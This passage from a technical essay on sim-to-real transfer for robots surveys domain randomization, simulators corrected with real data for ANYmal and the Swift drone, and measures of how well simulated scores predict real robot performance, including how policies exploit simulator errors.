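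Randomization can also make a policy too cautious. If the real friction had been exactly the middle value, A would have scored 10 in reality, and B would have scored three points fewer. A wide range makes this worse, because the policy has to allow for conditions that the robot will never meet. A policy without memory has to use one compromise for all conditions, but a policy with memory can recover part of the loss by spending the first second testing the friction and then adapting to it.

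A policy with a high average can also have a dangerous weakness. One that scores 10 at four of the five friction values and 0 at the fifth averages 8, which is higher than B's 7, but it fails completely if the real friction is the fifth value. A designer worried about such cases could maximize the worst score instead of the average, but that would favour cautious policies even more.

ADR saves people from choosing the ranges, but they still have to choose which settings to vary, where the ranges start and how well the policy must do before the ranges widen.

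### When randomization is enough

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved conditions under which a policy trained this way must do well in reality. They compared it with the best possible policy for the real environment, π*, and studied the loss

V(π*; M, R) − V(π; M, R)

This differs from the reality gap because both scores come from the real environment. If the real task has T steps and each step is worth at most one point, the loss can't be greater than T.

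Their proofs assume that one version of the simulator matches the real environment exactly, that every version is equally likely, that the optimizer finds the best policy with memory for the whole set, and that the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited average time. If the set of versions is finite, or infinite but varies smoothly enough, the loss grows no faster than about √T, where T is the number of steps. For a task of 10,000 steps, √T is 100, or 1% of the maximum score. For a million steps, it is 1,000, or 0.1%. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large. If the set is finite and every two versions differ clearly somewhere, the loss grows even more slowly, as the cube of the logarithm of T.

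Such a policy can do well because it can use some of its early steps to work out which version it is in, and then act almost as well as a policy designed for that version. Those early steps matter less in longer tasks.

The first assumption rules out policy C. If one version of the simulator were identical to reality, an exploit that worked in every version would also work in reality. The theorem therefore doesn't cover errors that all the versions share. The robot hand violates the assumption that any state can be reached from any other, because it can't pick up a block it has dropped. Chen and colleagues showed that without this assumption the loss can grow in proportion to T, because a policy may make an irreversible mistake before it has learned which version it is in.

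The guarantee also weakens as the designer adds versions. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the bound for a finite set grows as N³ log N, where N is the number of versions, so doubling N makes it more than eight times as large. OpenAI's hand did better with wider ranges, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem limits only the worst case. The 2025 paper studies an alternative that uses recorded data from the real system to concentrate on plausible versions.

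### Dexterous hands in 2025 and 2026

Training in simulation is still the main way to teach robot hands to turn objects, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). The survey traces the method from OpenAI's two systems to DeXtreme and Visual Dexterity. DeXtreme trained a different hand in many simulators running in parallel on graphics processors. Visual Dexterity turned objects of unfamiliar shapes with the hand facing downwards.

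Newer systems randomize more of the simulation and let the policy use more senses. One varies a detailed 3D model of the scene so that a hand can work from a single ordinary camera in difficult lighting. Another simulates touch, which OpenAI had left out because it judged touch too hard to model, and the learned control of grip force works on a real hand without further training.

Language models now do some of the design work too. DrEureka uses one to choose what to randomize and by how much, and its settings work as well as human-designed ones on dexterous tasks. Its predecessor, Eureka, writes reward functions, which outperformed expert-written ones in 83% of 29 test environments. Eureka also trained a Shadow Hand to spin a pen, but only in simulation.

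Researchers are also correcting the simulators themselves. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes a recent method in which a neural network uses data that the robot collects without human help to learn how each joint of a hand really moves.

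## Walking robots and racing drones trained in simulators corrected with real data

Domain randomization makes a policy tolerate a simulator's errors. Engineers can also reduce those errors by measuring the real machine. System identification uses the measurements to set simulator parameters such as masses and friction. Residual correction adds a term, fitted to recorded data, to correct the errors that remain. The walking robot ANYmal and the racing drone Swift provide some of the strongest evidence that these methods can keep a policy from exploiting its simulator.

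### ANYmal's motors

ANYmal is a four-legged robot the size of a dog, weighing about 32 kg, with three motorized joints in each leg. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained policies that made it walk, run and get up after a fall. Ordinary mechanics described most of its body well, because its legs are stiff parts that turn on good ball bearings. They estimated the masses from the design files and expected errors of up to about 20%, since the files left out cables and electronics.

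The motors were much harder to model. When the policy outputs a target joint angle, one program converts it into a torque (a turning force), another converts the torque into an electric current, and a third converts the current into voltages. The motor then turns gears that load a spring, which moves the leg. These stages add delays and friction, and the robot can't measure everything that happens between them. An earlier model of the same kind of motor had nearly a hundred parameters, which engineers had to measure or take from data sheets.

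Hwangbo and colleagues replaced this part of the simulator with a small neural network. The network predicted each joint's torque from the joint's speed and its distance from the requested angle, each given for the present moment and for 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier.

To collect training data, the researchers moved the robot's feet in waves of different sizes and speeds and pushed the robot around by hand. They measured each of the 12 joints 400 times a second, which produced more than a million examples in less than four minutes. The waves had to cover a wide range of speeds because otherwise the simulated robot shook unnaturally.

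On data from the finished walking policies, the network's torque predictions were off by an average of 0.97 newton metres, for joints that could produce up to 40. An "ideal" motor model, which assumes that a motor delivers any torque instantly, was off by 5.74. The network's error was slightly lower, at 0.74, on examples held back from its own data, probably because the trained policies moved the joints in ways that the waves had not covered.

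### How a missing delay makes a robot shake

The researchers also trained policies with the ideal motor model and with a detailed model built by hand, whose delays and friction they had tuned for more than a week. They kept the rest of the training the same. On the robot, neither policy could take a step without falling. The legs shook violently, and the researchers thought the delays were probably the cause.

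A simple example shows how this can happen. Let x be a joint's error, and suppose that at each step the policy corrects it by k times the error it observes. Without a delay,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − kxₜ

If the correction arrives one step late, it depends on the previous error instead:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − kxₜ₋₁

The table shows what happens with k = 1.2 if the error starts at 1.

| Step | Error without delay | Error with delay |
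|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −1.4 |
| 5 | −0.0003 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.000003 | −2.6 |

Strong corrections work very well in a simulator without the delay, so an optimizer tends to favour them. Once the delay is included, the policy keeps correcting errors it has already corrected, and the swings grow by about 10% per step. They die out only if k is less than 1. A policy that corrects too strongly therefore exploits the simulator, because it works only with motors that respond faster than real ones.

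With the motor network in the simulator, the policies worked on the robot. One followed joystick commands for five minutes without a failure. Another, trained for speed, ran at 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.50 m/s on the robot, whose previous record was 1.2 m/s. The speed test was demanding because the policy used the motors' full torque and speed, which left little for correcting mistakes.

A third policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine starting positions, one of them almost upside down. It worked the first time it was tried on the robot, though the researchers later loosened its limits on joint speed to make it fully reliable. The policies kept working for more than three months, during which the team added about 2 kg of equipment and a drive with a spring three times as stiff, so they evidently did not depend on the exact motors the researchers had measured.

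### Mud, snow and stairs

These tests took place on flat ground. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, kept the learned motor model and took ANYmal outdoors. Their policy used only measurements of the joints and the body's movement, without cameras.

Training had two stages. A "teacher" policy first learned to walk using information only a simulator can supply, such as the exact shape of the ground and its friction. A "student" policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions from the robot's own recent measurements. The program kept choosing terrain that the policy could cross between 50% and 90% of the time, so the ground became harder as the policy improved.

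All the simulated ground was rigid, but the robot walked through mud, moss, snow, rubble, running water and thick vegetation. It also carried a 10 kg load, almost 23% of its weight, although the simulator had never included one. When a front foot caught on a step, the robot lifted it as high as 22.5 cm, compared with 12.9 cm in normal walking, a reflex nobody had programmed. A likely reason it coped is that mud and snow affect a leg much as slippery ground and unexpected steps do, and the simulator included both of those.

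In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) added depth sensors so that the robot could see a step before touching it. Their simulator stored the ground as a grid of heights, which turned the vertical face of each stair into a steep slope between neighbouring points. If the points were 4 cm apart, for example, the face of a 17 cm stair would slope at about 77 degrees instead of 90. During development, the policy learned to exploit these slanted edges and transferred poorly to the real robot.

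To remove this exploit, the researchers rebuilt the simulated stairs from boxes with vertical sides. Varying the height and depth of the stairs would not have removed it, because every stair built from the grid had slanted edges. They also trained the student policy with noisy, shifted or useless height readings, so that it learned to rely on feedback from the robot's legs when those readings were wrong.

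With the finished policy, ANYmal walked a 2.2 km mountain trail in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's estimate for people. The robot did not fall, and stopped only for new batteries and a detached shoe. Four ANYmals with the same policy covered more than 1,700 m without a fall in an underground robot competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and their team won the final. Later, in *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), a robot chose among several learned skills and climbed onto a platform 0.9 m high, with a motor at its maximum torque.

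### Swift and the human champions

A racing drone has less time to recover from a mistake than a walking robot. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that flies a four-rotor racing drone using only the drone's onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. The track had seven gates, and a race was three laps of 75 m each.

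The simulator made two important kinds of error. It did not predict the drone's acceleration exactly, and it missed errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, which drifted when fast flight blurred the camera images. The researchers corrected both in four steps:

1. They trained a policy in the original simulator for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes.
2. They flew it around the real track three times, for a total of about 50 seconds, while an outside camera system measured the drone's true position and movement.
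3. They compared these measurements with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own estimates, and fitted a correction to each set of differences.
4. They added the corrections to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

The corrected acceleration was

a = a_sim + a_res

where a_res was the average error in the five recorded moments most similar to the current one. This worked because the acceleration errors were much the same whenever the drone flew in the same way. The position errors varied from flight to flight, so the researchers used a statistical model, a Gaussian process, which can produce many different error patterns that fit the data. The policy therefore trained with random position errors, but measurements determined their size and pattern. The researchers did not randomize the drone's physics.

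Swift then raced three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift also flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time. With only 25 races, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of winning runs from about 39% to 79%. The results show that Swift could compete with champions, but not that it was better. Swift had some advantages, such as a reaction delay of 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, but the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often.

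Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from flying too slowly. The policy had no information about the other drone, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. The human pilots could continue after a crash, but Swift had not learned to. A change in lighting could also make its vision system fail. The simulator corrections applied only to one drone on one track.

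Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three alternatives in simulation: a policy trained in an uncorrected simulator, a policy trained with domain randomization, and a conventional program that followed a fastest path computed in advance. All four finished the track in an idealized simulator. Once the researchers added measured position errors or more realistic aerodynamics, only Swift could complete a lap. This test favoured Swift, which had trained with such data. The alternatives improved when they received the same data on position errors, but only Swift finished reliably.

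### How the researchers limited exploitation

The strongest evidence for correcting simulators with real data comes from ANYmal's motors, because changing only the motor model determined whether the robot ran or fell. But a correction is reliable only for movements like those in the data, and further training can lead a policy to move differently. One solution is to test the new policy on the real machine, record more data and correct the simulator again. Kaufmann and colleagues tried a second round, but it changed Swift's simulated lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round was apparently enough for that drone and track.

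Penalties on violent motion keep a policy away from movements that simulators often get wrong, such as the rapid twitching that gained energy in Sims's simulated water. Hwangbo and colleagues subtracted points for high torque, fast joints, slipping feet and sudden changes in torque. With strong penalties from the start, a robot tends to learn to stand still, so they multiplied the penalties by a factor that began at 0.3 and grew after every update:

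k_new = k_old^0.997

At this rate the factor passes 0.9 after about 810 updates. The robot therefore learned first to move and later to move gently. Miki and colleagues also ended a simulated rollout whenever a joint exceeded its torque limit.

Feedback stops small errors from adding up. Suppose a flaw in the model pushes a robot 1 mm off course at every step. If the robot follows a fixed plan, it is 20 cm off after 200 steps. If it also corrects a fifth of its current error at each step, the error levels off at 5 mm, where each correction cancels the 1 mm push. ANYmal's walking policy chose new joint targets 200 times a second. But the example with the delay shows that a policy that uses feedback can still exploit a simulator if the timing is wrong.

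The researchers used random variation to account for what they could not measure well, training ANYmal's first policies on 30 versions of the robot with masses that differed by up to 15%. Lee and colleagues used both randomization and the motor network, but found that rough ground also required the two-stage training, the gradually harder terrain and a policy that used its recent history.

### How far the successes extend

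Researchers rarely write papers about policies that never worked on the robot, so published successes are a selected sample, like the published stories of exploits. Da and colleagues write that walking policies trained in simulators often fail in practice.

A record without failures can also be too short to prove much. In an earlier round of the DARPA competition, the policy from Lee and colleagues completed four one-hour missions without failing. If failures happen at random at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in four hours is e^(−4r). This is still 5% when r is 0.75, so the record alone can't rule out an average of one failure every 80 minutes. The hike and the other outdoor tests make such a high rate less likely, though they took place under different conditions.

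Walking and racing also suit this kind of training. A bad step has visible effects within a fraction of a second, and the robot can usually make up for it with the next one. It can't do that after stepping off a cliff. Lee and colleagues point out that the policy without cameras would walk off one if commanded to. Miki and colleagues warn that their policy might step off a narrow ledge, because it acts as if the ground continues beyond what the sensors detect. The same methods would be harder to trust in a task where mistakes are permanent or show up only much later.

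Trials on the real machine were also the final test. Miki and colleagues learned that the slanted stairs were a problem from poor transfer to the real robot. Hwangbo and colleagues found that a small difference in the design of their neural networks could make policies that performed similarly in simulation perform very differently on the robot. A successful trial doesn't show that the simulator is right. The policy that steered a small aircraft towards moving targets worked in real flights despite the bug in its simulator.

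### Humanoid robots and the cost of accuracy

By 2026, engineers were applying the same cycle of measuring, training, testing and correcting to humanoid robots. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue that this effort can hinder learning. Several of them work at Apptronik, which makes the humanoid robot Apollo. They accept that the cycle has worked well but describe two drawbacks.

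One drawback of correcting a simulator with real data is that engineers become tied to that simulator. Measurements that make one physics engine match a robot may not work in another, because the engines handle physics differently. After months of tuning, switching can take too much work, even if another simulator has better tools for learning.

The other cost is that an accurate simulator can make a large robot harder to train. Early in training, the policy tries random joint positions. The joint's controller multiplies the distance to the requested position by a number called the gain, and applies the result as torque. Heavier and taller robots need higher gains to hold themselves up against gravity. If every length grows by a factor of c, mass grows by c³ and the required gain, which is proportional to mass times height, grows by c⁴. The motors' maximum torque grows only by c³, so

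gain / maximum torque ∝ c

A robot twice as tall needs 16 times the gain but has only 8 times the torque. If a random movement needed 60% of the small robot's torque, the same movement would need 120% of the large robot's. The large robot's motors would keep hitting their limits, and the policy would learn little from its random movements. Lower gains make learning easier, but the policy then transfers badly to the real robot.

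Morgenstein and colleagues therefore use two simulators. A policy first learns to walk in an idealized one with low gains and no delays, joint friction or torque limits. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to predict the robot's next pose. A second policy, the one that runs on Apollo, then trains in a carefully measured simulator, where it earns rewards for matching the predicted poses. It has to produce the movement with realistic motors, even if the first policy relied on impossibly strong ones.

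The torque calculation gives a plausible reason for the difficulty, but the case study is weak evidence for the solution. It covers one robot, reports no success rates on the hardware and does not compare the method with training in the accurate simulator from the start. The final policy also still depends on an accurate simulator that engineers have matched to the robot.

### Using a simulator to learn how to explore

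Sometimes no available simulator is accurate enough for a policy to transfer to the real world. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues found in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) that such a simulator can still be useful. They trained a policy in simulation to push a puck to a target with a robot arm, and it failed in all six real trials.

They then used the simulator to train exploratory policies that moved the puck in many different ways. They ran these policies on the real arm and used the resulting data to train a policy for the actual task. This approach succeeded in all six trials. An exploratory policy can be useful even if the puck ends up somewhere other than the simulator predicted, because learning how the puck slides only requires hitting it in enough different ways, not with the precision needed to push it to an exact place.

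Wagenmaker and colleagues also studied the problem mathematically. They assumed that, for every situation and action, the simulated and real probabilities of any outcome differ by at most ε. Suppose a task has H steps, each worth at most one point. The chance that a simulated rollout and a real one come apart is at most ε per step, or Hε in total, and this can change the score by at most H points. The reality gap of any policy is therefore no larger than

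H²ε

For 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, this is 10 points out of 100. The policy that scores best in the simulator could then be up to 20 points worse in reality than the best possible policy, because the simulator could overrate the first by 10 points and underrate the second by 10.

More training in the same simulator can't remove this loss, but data from the real environment can. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, exploratory policies from the simulator reduce the number of real trials needed from exponential to polynomial. These conditions include that the two environments share the same reward and that their probabilities have a fairly simple mathematical structure. The limit on ε also has to hold in every situation, including rare ones like the collision that threw Sims's jumpers into the air. A simulator that is accurate on average but badly wrong in a few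 places would have a large ε, and the bound would then put almost no limit on how much a policy could gain by exploiting those errors.

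## Navigation robots and the test of whether simulated scores predict real ones

Researchers can check a simulator more directly than with a mathematical bound by running the same policies in the simulator and on the robot, then seeing whether the policies that do better in one also do better in the other. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) did this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* for a wheeled robot that finds its way around a room.

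They argued that people should judge a simulator mainly by this kind of agreement rather than by its realism. Collins and colleagues instead judged simulators by how closely they reproduced a robot arm's recorded movements. The two standards can give different results, because a simulator that gets every movement slightly wrong may still rank policies correctly.

### A room and its scanned copy

In Kadian and colleagues' task, the robot starts in a room it has never seen and must reach a point given only by its distance and direction. At each step it moves forward 0.25 m, turns 30 degrees, or stops. A run succeeds if the robot stops within 0.2 m of the goal in at most 200 steps.

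The simulator, Habitat, lets a simulated robot move through 3D scans of real buildings. The Habitat Challenge, a 2019 competition, ranked navigation policies entirely in simulation. To test whether such a ranking would hold on a real robot, the researchers placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 m room, in three arrangements. They scanned each arrangement and loaded the scans into Habitat.

The researchers trained nine policies by reinforcement learning, for 500 million steps each, in scans of 72 other buildings. The policies differed in their sensors and in their simulator settings during training. In each arrangement, each policy then repeated each of five trips three times in the real room and three times in its simulated copy. Of the 810 runs, the 405 real ones took 40.5 hours and the 405 simulated ones took less than a minute.

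One score was the success rate. The other, SPL, or "success weighted by path length", also rewards short routes:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeds and 0 if it fails, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the robot took. A robot that travels 10 m to reach a goal when the shortest route is 8 m scores 0.8 for that run.

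To compare simulation with reality, the researchers used the ordinary Pearson correlation, which they called the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient. If policy i scores xᵢ in the simulator and yᵢ on the robot, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The result is 1 if the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie on a rising straight line, and about 0 if the simulated scores have no linear relation to the real ones.

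The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success under the Habitat Challenge settings. All but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, yet their success rates on the robot varied widely.

### Sliding along walls

Part of the trouble was that Habitat let the simulated robot slide along obstacles when it hit them. If it met a wall at an angle of 30 degrees, for example, a forward step of 0.25 m would carry it about 0.22 m along the wall. The real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact.

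Sliding also distorted the measured length of the route. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line cut through an obstacle, so a simulated robot could appear to take a shorter route than was possible for a real one. Sliding was a deliberate feature, because it makes a character easier for a person to steer, and several other simulators and game engines had it too.

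Kadian and colleagues describe sliding as an exploit that the policies learned, and write that such policies "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their own results are less clear-cut. Only three of the nine policies had trained with sliding on, and they ranked third, fourth and sixth by SPL on the real robot. When the researchers tested all nine in other scanned buildings, switching sliding off lowered SPL by an average of 0.27 for those three and 0.17 for the other six. The three probably depended more on sliding, though they had also trained without noise in their movements, which might explain some of the difference.

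The policy whose Habitat score was most inflated in the scanned room, by 0.25, had trained with sliding turned off. It could not have learned to exploit sliding, but during the test it could still slide past obstacles that would have stopped the real robot. An error in a test simulator can therefore distort a ranking even if the policies never trained with that error.

The researchers next looked for the settings that gave the highest correlation. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements. The best of the 22 combinations had no sliding and no noise.

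| Measure | Challenge settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The improvement is large, but the tuned figures are probably too favourable. Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using nine policies, then reported results on the same nine, with none held back for a separate check. With so few policies, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.844 is also wide, running from about 0.41 to 0.97 by a standard formula. The best setting had no noise, which is odd because real robots never move exactly as commanded. The researchers suspected that their noise model was wrong.

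The room was easy to copy. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) points out that its obstacles were large boxes, its floor was even and it had no doors. Even so, small flaws in the scan mattered. Deleting 5% of the triangles in the scanned surfaces lowered the correlation by 23%.

### Correlation, rank agreement and the cost of a wrong ranking

A single exploit can make simulated scores much worse at predicting real ones. In an invented example with five policies, the simulated scores of policies A to D are each 0.1 too high. Policy E depends on a simulator error such as sliding, so it always succeeds in simulation but rarely on the robot.

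| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Simulated rank | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |

For A to D alone, the correlation is exactly 1. Adding E reduces it to 0.22. If the designer fixes the error and E's simulated score drops to 0.2, the correlation returns to 1.

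The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of policy i, and n is the number of policies, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

In the example, four policies are off by one rank and E is off by four, so Σdᵢ² is 20 and ρ is 0. A simpler measure is the share of pairs in the right order, which is 6 out of 10 here because E is wrongly ranked above the other four.

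Neither measure accounts for how much misranked policies differ in real performance. Confusing two policies that succeed 80% and 81% of the time hardly matters, but choosing E over D would lower the success rate by 70 percentage points. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. A policy's maximum rank violation is the largest difference in real scores between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. The MMRV is the average of these values over all policies, and it is 0 for a perfect ranking. For A to E the values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, so the MMRV is 0.46.

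A correlation of 1 doesn't show that a policy is reliable enough to use, because the simulated scores may all be too high, as they were for A to D. MMRV can look good simply because the policies have similar real success rates. If those rates all lie within 5 percentage points of each other, MMRV can't exceed 0.05, even if the simulator ranks the policies in reverse order.

Combining several tasks in one correlation can also hide ranking errors. Suppose policies A and B score 0.8 and 0.9 on an easy task in simulation but 0.9 and 0.8 in reality, and 0.1 and 0.2 on a hard task in simulation but 0.2 and 0.1 in reality. The simulated ranking is wrong on both tasks, yet the correlation over all four points is 0.96, because both policies score much higher on the easy task in simulation and in reality. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, combines tasks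 this way because four methods per task are too few for stable rank statistics. It also reports MMRV for each task, which would reveal these errors.

### Simulators built to test robot arms

Li and colleagues introduced MMRV along with SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for testing robot arms. The policies had learned from recordings of real robots, so the simulator served only to test them. The researchers adjusted the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements, placed a photograph of the real background behind it, and matched the colours and textures of the robot and objects, but they did not try to copy each scene exactly.

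Six policies were tested on one robot at picking up a can, moving objects next to each other, and opening and closing drawers. Over these tasks, the average correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.924, and the MMRV was 0.056. A common shortcut is to measure how well a policy predicts the actions in recorded demonstrations. Its correlation with real scores was 0.308, and its MMRV was 0.375.

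The high correlation depends partly on which policies the researchers chose. For the can, it was 0.98 over all six policies, but it drops to 0.62 without the two weakest, which succeeded in 29% and 13% of real trials. The three best policies succeeded in 92%, 91% and 85% of real trials, and the simulator ranked them in reverse order. With 75 real trials per policy, differences this small could be chance, so the reversal is weak evidence against SIMPLER. Still, the simulator was much better at separating good policies from bad ones than at ranking the good ones.

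A second robot had only three policies, and a correlation across so few can be almost meaningless. In a block-stacking task, the correlation between simulated and real success was 1.000. Two of the policies never succeeded in either simulation or reality, so any success by the third in both would have produced the same figure.

SIMPLER also predicted how two policies, Octo-Base and RT-1-X, would respond to a change in the robot's appearance. In simulation, Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, and RT-1-X was less so. When the researchers then covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to zero, and RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%.

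A success rate leaves out other important things, such as whether a policy could damage the robot. On the drawer tasks, operators stopped one policy after two real trials because of that risk. The same policy had a success rate of 14% in the simulator.

Newer policies often use a camera on the robot's wrist. SIMPLER's flat background photograph doesn't work for a moving camera, so *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built scenes from short videos. It used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured discs and can draw it from any angle, while a physics engine computed the motion. It compared four policies in six real scenes and their simulated copies, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy in each scene. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9, and in the worst scene it was 0.81.

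These figures came after brief extra training of the policies on about 350 demonstrations from other simulated scenes. Without it, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, apparently because they were sensitive to small differences in lighting and shadows. Anyone who uses PolaRiS this way therefore has to alter a policy slightly before testing it.

Jain and colleagues also tested their policies on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good. LIBERO couldn't rank the policies because almost all of them did well on it, and success rates in Habitat had the same problem.

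A larger comparison, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), is less encouraging about SIMPLER. It covers five newer policies, all vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials, varying the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects. The table shows the average agreement between simulated and real results over these changes. SIMPLER did not include new objects, so its average covers only the first three kinds of change.

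| Simulator | Pearson r | Spearman ρ | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER's correlation was less than half the figure from 2024, so a good correlation from one set of policies may not hold for the next. The robot, the tasks and the policies had all changed, and the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the drop. The averages also hide large differences. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the wording changed, but when the appearance changed, its rank correlation was zero and the policy that performed worst in reality came second.

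Agreement between simulated and real scores also depends on how the simulated scene is built. In *ReVeal* (2026), three ways of reconstructing the same workspaces from images gave correlations of 0.773, 0.850 and 0.960. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) describes an attempt to use image-quality scores to identify, before any real trials, which reconstructions would produce wrong policy rankings.

### Video models as examiners

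Some researchers replace the physics engine with a neural network that generates video. The network receives a first image and the robot's actions, and predicts what the cameras would show next. A person or another AI model then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded. Using a video model saves the work of modelling each object, but the generated objects may violate the laws of physics.

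Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their video model preserved the relative ranking of policies and reproduced arm movements well, but simulated objects less well when the robot touched them. Jain and colleagues had worse results with Ctrl-World, an open video model. It often generated false outcomes when the robot touched something, and its policy rankings were clearly wrong, with an MMRV of 0.22.

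When a video model errs, it typically shows a success that would not have happened in reality. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies on three tasks in two video models, and both models tended to make the tasks easier than they really were. *ProWorld* (2026) warns that a video model will overestimate how well policies perform unless it reproduces the results of failed actions. Those results are hard to learn from successful demonstrations, which contain few examples of failures such as a gripper closing on empty air.

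Results from 2026 nevertheless show high agreement between simulated and real scores. ProWorld's scores had Pearson and Spearman correlations of 0.95 and 0.94 with real success rates, for three policies on four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used a video model to evaluate six policies on the same 90 sessions each, and reported a correlation of 0.983 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV, where lower is better) of 0.002. The language model GPT-5 was used to label which videos showed a success.

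These two results test different abilities. In ProWorld, the policy used the generated images to choose its next action, as it would on a robot. The other model received each policy's whole sequence of actions at once. If those actions came from the real sessions, as the matching suggests, they already included the policy's reactions to the real scene, and someone had to run the robot first to obtain them. The result would then show that the model can predict the outcome of a given series of movements, which is easier than predicting how a policy will behave.

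Some agreement figures involve no real robot. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares a video model's success rates with those from another simulator, so an error shared by both could make the agreement look better than it is.

*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but are useful for ranking policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that an evaluator should not only rank policies but also reproduce each policy's real success rate and risks. A test that reports only success would not meet that standard, because it would miss a policy that endangers the robot, like the one Li and colleagues' operators stopped.

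### Policies trained to do well in the test

Most of these agreement figures come from policies that learned by imitating demonstrations. Their training did not reward high scores in the test simulator, so it did not encourage them to exploit that simulator's errors. In the five-policy example, someone who tested only A to D would find a perfect correlation and might then use the simulator to train a new policy. If that training produced E, they could not have predicted the mismatch between its simulated and real scores from the earlier correlation.

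Kadian and colleagues' policies come closer to this case because they trained by reinforcement learning in Habitat. But none of the nine trained with both sliding and movement noise turned off, as they were in the tuned simulator. So the correlation of 0.844 doesn't show how well the tuned simulator would rank policies optimized in it.

Researchers could test this by taking an evaluator that agrees well with real trials, training policies to maximize its score for increasingly long periods, and measuring the agreement again on a robot. None of these evaluation studies did so. The swarm experiments give a reason to expect the agreement to weaken, since the simulator used to optimize those policies ranked pairs of them slightly worse than chance.

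*A Practical Recipe* reports that a small amount of extra training on simulated demonstrations raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875, but warns that too much can fit a policy to fixed movements and hide how well it copes with change. Jain and colleagues found that the correlation rose within a few hundred training steps but fell when training went on too long. In both studies the policies imitated demonstrations and did not search for a high score, so the decline is a sign of overfitting, not exploitation.

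Imitation may also explain a more favourable result in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), which tracks policies as they learn to handle soft objects. One policy for packing a toy peaked after 5,000 training steps and got much worse by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. Evolved swarm policies, by contrast, kept improving in simulation as they got worse in reality. The soft-object study had only 16 to 27 test runs for each stage of training, so smaller changes could be due to chance.

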